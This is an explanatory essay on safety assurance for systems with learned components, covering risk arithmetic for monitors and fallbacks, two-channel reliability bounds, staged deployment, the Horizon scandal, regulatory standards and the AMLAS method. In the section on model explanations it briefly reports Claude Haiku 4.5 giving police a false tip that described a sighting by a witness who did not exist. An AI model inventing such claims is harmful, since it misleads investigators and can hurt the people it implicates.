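*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* points out that an inconclusive test is not proof and leaves the question open. A checker can also accept a conclusion that is false. The paper's worked example could apply to a program that searches the fleet's records for near misses. Suppose 1% of the events it proposes are real, and a checker accepts 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, the checker accepts 90 real events and 99 false ones, so more than half of the accepted events are false.

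Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues use the word "defeater" for a reason why a claim might not hold. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, such as a test set with few night scenes, while a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a recorded collision. Listing each defeater beside the claim it applies to makes people less likely to treat an open question as settled just because nobody raised it again.

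### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

A language-model agent can explain any of its decisions on request, but the explanation, like a stated confidence, is only more generated text, so it is not a reliable record of the reason. An explanation written after the decision cannot have caused it, and the model may have no reliable access to the calculation that did. An investigator who trusted the sighting reported in Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police would have looked for a witness who did not exist.

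Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is somewhat better evidence, because it can influence the answer, but it can still leave out whatever influenced the answer most.

An agent's explanation of its decision is useful as a hypothesis to test. If an agent refuses a refund and gives a missing receipt as the reason, an engineer can rerun the same request with the receipt attached. If the agent still refuses, the missing receipt was at most part of the reason. If it now pays, the receipt probably mattered. The engineer may have to run both versions several times because the model's answers vary. The reruns are reproducible if the record contains the full input and the model version. Without reruns, the agent's reason remains an unresolved question.

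### Records that nobody could challenge

The British Post Office's Horizon system shows what can happen when people treat a computer's records as true and those affected cannot test them. Horizon was accounting software, with no learned components, that Fujitsu developed for Post Office branches and the Post Office introduced in 1999. In the *Introduction* to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report, the chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, describes bugs that produced "illusory" gains and losses in branch accounts, and finds that some staff at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about them.

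The Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, who ran its branches, for the missing money. UK courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015 because of the faulty software, according to *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025). The inquiry found that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

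The law made the records hard to challenge. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament then repealed that rule, according to the Law Gazette, leaving a presumption that the computer was operating correctly, which a defendant could rebut only with evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* adds that the Post Office had argued for the change, and that subpostmasters who blamed the software could not prove it was at fault. By the end of September 2026, over 14,000 claimants had received about £1.7 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

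Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the presumption. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a law to abolish it but withdrew the proposal, expecting change through court rules instead, as Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. In that debate, Lord Arbuthnot cited a minister's letter describing stricter rules abroad: France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He observed that criminal courts in both countries continue to function.

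One reasonable objection to going back to the old rule is that almost every case now involves some computer output. According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish a computer's correct working every time, and approved draft rules on computer evidence for consultation only. A compromise would be to require proof only when someone raises a specific doubt, but that works only if the person can get the information needed to raise one. Hansard records Baroness Kidron asking how anyone could contest a glitch without proper access to the system that produced it.

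The presumption suits learned components even less than it suited Horizon, because a learned component can be wrong while working exactly as built. Showing that it was "operating correctly" therefore gives little reason to believe a particular output. A log protected against alteration would not have helped the subpostmasters either, because it would have preserved the false shortfalls.

An operator that uses its records against someone should disclose the input, the software version and the list of known errors, and let an independent expert rerun the decision. It also has to archive old models and the software they ran on for as long as anyone can dispute their outputs, because nobody can rerun a decision after the operator deletes the version that made it.

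## Estimating the risk of the whole system and getting it approved

Before a system goes into service, someone has to estimate how often it will cause harm, and a regulator or the operator has to accept the estimate. Nobody can measure the whole system's rarest failures in advance, so the estimate usually starts from figures for individual components.

### Adding up the parts

Suppose a car's learned component creates a hazard once in 1,000 hours. The monitor misses one hazard in 100, and the fallback fails one time in 1,000 when the monitor calls it. Harm follows if the monitor misses the hazard, or if it reacts and the fallback fails. The rate of harm is then

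10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

or about once in 91,000 hours. Missed hazards account for nine tenths of this, so a better fallback would hardly change the result.

This calculation assumes that every hazard is equally hard for the safeguards, although failures tend to coincide on the same difficult cases. Suppose 5% of hazards defeat both the monitor and the fallback. A person in dark clothes on a wet road, for example, is hard to detect and hard to stop for. The rate becomes

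10⁻³ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.011) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

Shared failures account for more than four fifths of the second estimate. In a fleet of 100 cars that each drive 300 hours a month, the first estimate means one harmful event every three months and the second means nearly two a month. The shared failures also determine which improvements are worth making.

| Change to the system | Harmful events per hour |
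|---|---|
| None | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Monitor misses one hazard in 1,000 instead of one in 100 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Only 0.5% of hazards defeat both safeguards | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Component creates a tenth as many hazards of every kind | 0.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Component creates a tenth as many hazards, but all the shared ones remain | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last two rows show the same tenfold improvement in the learned component. In the first of these, training removes easy and hard hazards alike. In the second, it removes only easy ones, which the safeguards were already handling, so the system barely gets safer. An average error rate doesn't distinguish these cases.

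The estimate also leaves out hazards the monitor cannot detect and accidents the safeguards cause. If the monitor's sensors can detect only 80% of the kinds of hazard the car meets, the other 20% add 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than everything in the table. If the monitor stops the car needlessly once in 100 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 leads to a collision, that adds 10⁻⁶ per hour. This is small beside the other figures but ten times the 10⁻⁷ per hour required for a self-driving car to be ten times safer than a human driver.

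The 5% is the hardest figure to justify. The example fleet meets about 30 hazards a month, so by the 3/n rule two months without a joint failure would support a share below 5%. But to reach 10⁻⁷ per hour, at most one hazard in 10,000 may get past all the safeguards. Showing that takes 30,000 hazards, or 30 million hours of driving, the same as testing the 10⁻⁷ directly. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) makes the general point that a monitor does not reduce the amount of testing needed for a statistical demonstration, because nobody can estimate its effectiveness separately from the vehicle it guards. Engineers can provoke hazards on a test track to save time, but then they have to show that the provoked hazards are as hard as the real ones.

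Correlated failures don't always make a system worse. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers of checks for language-model agents, with a service robot in a care home as their example. The first layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the rules, such as not disturbing residents during rest periods. The second checks that the surroundings are ones in which the robot has permission to act, and the third controls the movement itself. Each layer checks something the others cannot, so the robot is safe only if all three hold:

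P(safe) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Here p₂ is the probability that the second layer holds given that the first did, and p₃ is the probability that the third holds given that the first two did. A designer who knows only each layer's overall success rate can still calculate a lower bound on the probability that all three hold by adding the three rates and subtracting 2. This bound doesn't assume that the layers are independent. If each layer holds 99% of the time, the robot is safe at least 97% of the time. If the layers always fail together, it is safe 99% of the time.

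With a backup, the effect is the reverse, because a backup helps only if it works when the other layer fails. Before treating an estimate as cautious, a designer therefore has to decide whether a layer backs up another or checks something different. Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula that adds back the probability that pairs of layers fail together. The formula can overestimate safety, although they present it as a lower bound. For three layers that fail only together, 1% of the time, it gives a probability of safety of 100%.

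### A checker that may have no faults

Engineers can multiply the failure rates of two fallible parts only if the parts fail independently. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) proved that engineers can safely multiply two other probabilities in one special case. The system has two channels, either of which can put it in a safe state. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails, while channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain no faults. The two probabilities are that A fails on a given demand and that B contains a fault.

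The problem arose in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant. Its primary protection system ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was free of faults, so the requirement was only that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler. Engineers could plausibly claim it had no design faults, but a regulator would want to know the probability that the claim was true.

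Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B contains any fault.

1. The system fails only if A fails and B has a fault, because a faultless B always acts when it should.
2. To be cautious, assume that if B has a fault, it fails on every demand on which A fails.
3. Whether B has a fault is a fixed fact about B, the same on every demand. Learning that it has one gives no information about whether A will fail on this demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

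The result is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. The third step does not hold for two fallible channels, because both tend to fail on the same hard demands. An assessor would then need to know how strongly the difficulty of demands for A varies with their difficulty for B, which can rarely be measured.

"No fault" here means that B never violates the critical safety properties, however long it runs. A proof that B's code meets its specification is good evidence for this but doesn't guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby hold that if B fails a single test, the claim can no longer be made and the channel must be replaced entirely.

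The bound applies when p_A and p_B are known, but in practice assessors only have beliefs about them, and these beliefs can be linked. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would affect B as well. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that both probabilities are zero or that p_A is 0.002 and p_B is 0.02. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, and their product is 10⁻⁵, but the average of the products is 2 × 10⁻⁵.

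Littlewood and Rushby argue that such a link can come only from something above both channels, such as a shared mechanism or a misread requirement. They therefore set aside a probability C for a fault of this kind, assume that both channels fail whenever it exists, and use

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

An Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008 shows why C matters. The diverse flight-control software on Airbus airplanes has a long record with apparently no critical failure. The accident came from a poor algorithm for removing spikes from angle-of-attack data, and that algorithm had no diverse backup. Sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse design.

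Littlewood and Rushby think 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for C but suggest using 10⁻⁵. This follows British practice, where assessors commonly reject any claim below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for a single system. Britain's civil nuclear industry has a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. With C at 10⁻⁵, the total in the example is 2 × 10⁻⁵, and making B ten times less likely to have a fault lowers it only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

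Whether that is good enough depends on how often demands arise. If a reactor needs shutting down once every ten years, a shutdown would fail once every 500,000 years. If a car meets a person in its path once an hour, it would hit somebody every 50,000 hours, which is 200 times the target rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The car's designers therefore have to make the guarded pair reliable and also make demands on it rare.

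The bound is also an average over two different outcomes. Suppose the learned component creates a hazard once in 1,000 hours and engineers are 99% confident that the monitor and fallback have no fault. The average rate of harm is then at most 10⁻⁵ per hour. The actual rate is probably zero for all the hazards the monitor covers, but there is a 1% chance of a fault that could raise it to as much as 10⁻³ per hour. Every car of that design would have the fault, and the example fleet could have 30 harmful events a month.

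Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement from a perfect channel to a "quasi-perfect" one, which may fail, but so rarely that the difference has no practical effect, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Neither version helps with a guard that relies on learned perception, since nobody can plausibly claim that it is free of faults.

### Growing a fleet on evidence from its own service

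If the 1% doubt about the monitor is justified, early service should soon reveal the fault. Staged deployment relies on this, using a small fleet's record to justify a larger one. The supporting calculation is called conservative Bayesian inference.

Bayesian inference updates a prior belief using evidence. A full calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and no engineer can justify one. Bishop and colleagues explain that in the conservative version, the assessor states only one or two facts about the prior, such as 95% confidence that there are no faults, and calculates the worst result consistent with them.

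Suppose θ is the probability that the system has no faults, and that a faulty one fails λ times per hour. After n hours without failure, the probability of m more is

[θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−λ(n + m))] / [θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−λn)]

Since nobody knows λ, the assessor uses the value that makes this probability smallest, which is about 0.24/n if θ is 95% and m is ten times n. The most dangerous fault is therefore one rare enough to go undetected in the tests but common enough to cause a failure soon afterwards. The table gives the highest possible chance of a failure in the next period.

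| Length of the next period | 95% confident of no faults | 50% confident of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the hours driven so far | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| The same as the hours driven so far | 1.3% | 17% |
| Ten times as long | 3.6% | 40% |
| A hundred times as long | 4.7% | 48% |

In the first column, the risk never exceeds the initial 5% doubt that the system is fault-free, because a system without faults never fails. With no prior confidence, the rule n/(n + m) gives a 91% chance of a failure in a period ten times as long as the test. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the prior confidence, and the driving adds to it.

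An operator can use the table to plan how fast to expand a fleet. Suppose test cars have driven 100 car-years without failure and the operator accepts a 1.3% risk at each stage. Each year, the fleet may then drive as far as the total driven before that year, which means 100 cars in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. Accepting a 3.6% risk allows 1,000 cars in the first year and 11,000 in the second. Bishop and colleagues call the further driving allowed within the accepted risk the "confidence horizon". A growing fleet reaches it in less calendar time than a fleet of constant size.

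Staged deployment needs far less road testing because a company can limit its claim to the next year of a small fleet, though that is a much weaker claim. To be 95% confident that a self-driving car kills no more people per mile than the average US driver, a company needs 275 million miles without a fatality. Bishop and colleagues report that prior confidence can reduce this to 69 million, but only if the company is already 90% sure that its cars are 100 times safer than the target. Most test fleets can't drive either distance.

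The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to this approach, often called bootstrapping, when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when it starts from justified prior confidence. He also points out that early adopters bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical under the British principle that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets operators start at a tolerable level of risk and reduce it with experience. Their argument applies to passengers who know they are early adopters, but less well to pedestrians, who never chose to take part.

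A second, "backup" argument can protect the early adopters by limiting the risk if the first argument is wrong. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) showed that it reduces the initial risk but stops helping after a while. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, and can also show that even a faulty version would fail at most once in 100,000 hours. The risk of a failure in the first 10,000 hours is then at most 0.5% instead of 5%. After a million hours without failure, the backup argument adds almost nothing, because any remaining fault probably causes failures less often than once in 100,000 hours.

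The table applies mainly to the conventional guards, because learned components don't yet meet Koopman's condition and even the 50% column may be too generous for them.

### Working back from the target to the model

An estimate can also start from the risk that a system is allowed to pose and work back to the accuracy its model needs. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) does this in five steps for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network searches camera images for the sign. The system can also brake, but Pai's analysis covers only the warning.

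1. Pilots watch for signs themselves, so a failure of the warning counts as minor. FAA guidance allows minor failures up to 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, which is a diagram of how failures of the parts combine, divides this allowance among the causes. After an adjustment for the number of signs an aircraft passes, the learned part may miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.
3. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, a pilot who reacts in 3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 66 m to stop. The system has to detect signs from 85 m, which leaves about 1.2 seconds, or 12 images.
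4. Ordinary software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12 images. The system therefore misses a sign only if the network misses it in seven or more.
5. If p is the chance of missing the sign in one image, the chance of missing it in at least seven is Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12. This stays within 2 × 10⁻⁴ as long as p is below about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1.

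So a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten appears to be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000. An earlier analysis of the same system allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image with a threshold of five images. By Pai's formula, that combination misses about two signs in 5,000, twice the limit.

The formula wrongly assumes that the network's errors in the 12 images are independent, even though the images show the same sign about a tenth of a second apart. If the errors were independent, a network that missed the sign in one image out of 50 would meet the 10⁻⁹ limit that aviation sets for catastrophic failures, which is implausible.

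Suppose instead that 2% of signs stand in strong glare, and that the network misses these in 90% of images and other signs in about 8%. Its average miss rate is still 10%, so it meets the requirement for single images. But it fails to confirm almost every sign in glare. These failures make up nearly 2% of all signs, about 100 times the allowance.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements but not for verifying them. The distinction is fair only if the tests include the requirement for whole encounters with a sign. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 15,000 encounters without a missed sign. Pai calculates that checking the rate for single images takes at least 26,393 independent samples, but that test would not reveal the problem with glare.

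The derivation is still useful because it shows which assumptions the system's safety depends on. It also shows that the model's requirement comes from the braking distance, the pilot's reaction time and the confirmation rule as much as from the hazard. A benchmark score reflects none of these. Pai leaves out false alarms in single images and notes that this makes the current requirements too optimistic.

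### What regulators and standards accept

Approval bodies differ in how much credit they give to the design around a learned component and how much evidence they want about the component itself.

Civil aviation regulators set numerical targets for the failure probability of hardware. For conventional software, they require a rigorous development process, with more rigour where failures are more severe, but don't ask for a failure probability. Learned components don't fit this scheme, because a careful process can still produce a model that is wrong in 5% of cases. Pai expects regulators to assign such components both a level of rigour and a numerical target.

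ASTM's F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time. Designers derive requirements for the monitor, switch and recovery function from the standard, add them to the specification of the larger system, and verify them there. They can then use functions that lack the usual certification evidence, such as car components with a long service history, and products whose source code is unavailable. They can also upgrade the complex function with little change to the certification. ASTM intended the practice for unmanned aircraft, though it says the practice may suit some aspects of crewed ones. The standard is voluntary, so it counts toward approval only where an aviation authority accepts it.

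The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has focused more on the component. Its 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works with them, and calls for "learning assurance", a documented process for data, training and testing. A monitor with a conventional backup can reduce any risk that remains after this process. Pai notes that the concept paper does not explain how to derive a model's performance requirements from a safety target. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications. The industry's process standard, from a joint SAE and EUROCAE committee, had not been published when Pai wrote in 2025.

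For road vehicles, the functional safety standard ISO 26262 gives substantial credit to architecture by allowing designers to split the strictest safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements. In one permitted split, a monitor carries the whole requirement and the element it guards needs only ordinary quality management. Elements that share perception may not meet the independence condition. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for the learned element itself, including its data and an argument for its safety. UL 4600 requires a safety case but sets no pass mark and prescribes no design. Bishop and colleagues describe this safety case as one that the company keeps updating with feedback from operation.

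The UK's nuclear regulator asks for two "legs" of evidence about safety software: excellence in production, and independent measures that build confidence, including statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues consider this more realistic than the aviation approach, but they note that a nuclear system seldom has to meet an extreme target alone, because it is one of several diverse layers. The limits on claims described by Littlewood and Rushby then stop anyone from multiplying the layers' failure probabilities to get an implausibly small number.

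The US Food and Drug Administration mostly judges diagnostic software by its accuracy on patient data, often in comparison with a product already on the market. The main safeguard is the doctor, but it is well documented that doctors are a weak check on machine advice. In joint principles issued in 2021, the agency and its Canadian and British counterparts asked developers to consider how the doctor and the software perform together. In December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on how a manufacturer can get planned changes to a model approved in advance, along with the tests each change must pass.

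The EU's AI Act applies across sectors and sets no failure rates. Systems it classes as high-risk must record events automatically throughout their lifetime. They must be designed so that people can oversee them, override or stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be appropriately accurate and robust, and measures for robustness may include backup and fail-safe plans. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk uses from August 2026 and to products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Cars and aircraft remain under their own laws, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

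| Approach | Credit for the surrounding design | Evidence about the component |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21 | Nearly all of the safety argument | Little |
| EASA concept paper | Covers the risk that remains | Data, training and testing |
| ISO 26262 with ISO/PAS 8800 | High, if the parts are independent | Data, performance and a safety argument |
| UL 4600 | Whatever the safety case can justify | Whatever the safety case needs |
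| UK nuclear regulation | High, but with a limit for shared faults | Two legs for each system |
| US medical devices | Mainly the doctor | Accuracy on patient data |
| EU AI Act | Logs and human oversight | Accuracy and robustness, without figures |

The table does not rank the approaches by strictness. A drone company that follows the ASTM standard needs little evidence about its learned autopilot, but it must assure its monitor and recovery function to the level that the autopilot does not meet. Doing so is difficult when the monitor needs to perceive more than position and speed.

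### Arguing for the component itself

Where no adequate guard exists, a company has to argue that the component itself is safe enough. The most developed method for this is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages and provides a template argument for each, using the example of a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

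| Stage | What the engineers do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Derive the component's safety requirements from the system's | Detect a stop sign within 80 m in 95% of images |
| Requirements | Translate them into measures for a model | Score at least 0.90 on a standard measure of detection |
| Data | Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs that British roads don't have |
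| Training | Record and justify each design choice | Choose among candidates by weighing missed signs against false ones |
| Verification | Test on data the developers have not used | Find how much fog the model tolerates |
| Deployment | Show that the component still meets its requirements inside the system | Test it in the car |

Two other requirements limit false detections to under 1% of images and position errors to 1.2 m. The model must also reach its required score across different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The listed levels make 1,728 combinations, and the data should cover every one that can occur. At 100 images per combination, covering all 1,728 would take more than 170,000 images.

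AMLAS improves on ordinary practice, in which a team reports accuracy on a test set and leaves others to work out what it means for safety. In AMLAS, each claim must rest on a named piece of evidence, so a reviewer can find the weak points. In the example, a likely weak point is the step from the three safety requirements to a single score. That score combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, so a model could reach 0.90 by doing well on two and badly on the third. Paterson and colleagues say that engineers must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies all three requirements.

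The 95% figure is the other weak point because, as in Pai's analysis, it applies to single images, while the car's safety depends on whether the network misses the same sign repeatedly. Paterson and colleagues explain that engineers should derive such a figure from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, the number of signs on the road and the way the car combines successive images. They don't do that calculation for the example, so its figures illustrate the method but don't establish that a detector meeting them would be safe.

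The method also covers only models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. Paterson and colleagues exclude generative models such as large language models. A language-model agent has no list of labels to check and no bounded set of inputs to cover, so most of the data stage would need rethinking.

AMLAS provides evidence about the component, which supports the first figure in the numerical example, one hazard in 1,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 hours without a hazard would be enough to check that figure, and the example fleet drives that many hours in about three days. A guarded architecture supports the remaining factors in the estimate, which depend on the monitor, the fallback and the share of hazards that defeat both. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues likewise treat separately the evidence about a learned sensor alone, the same sensor behind a guard, and the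 whole system. A company with evidence only about the component can justify a claim of about 10⁻³ per hour, and would need a further 10,000-fold reduction elsewhere to reach 10⁻⁷.
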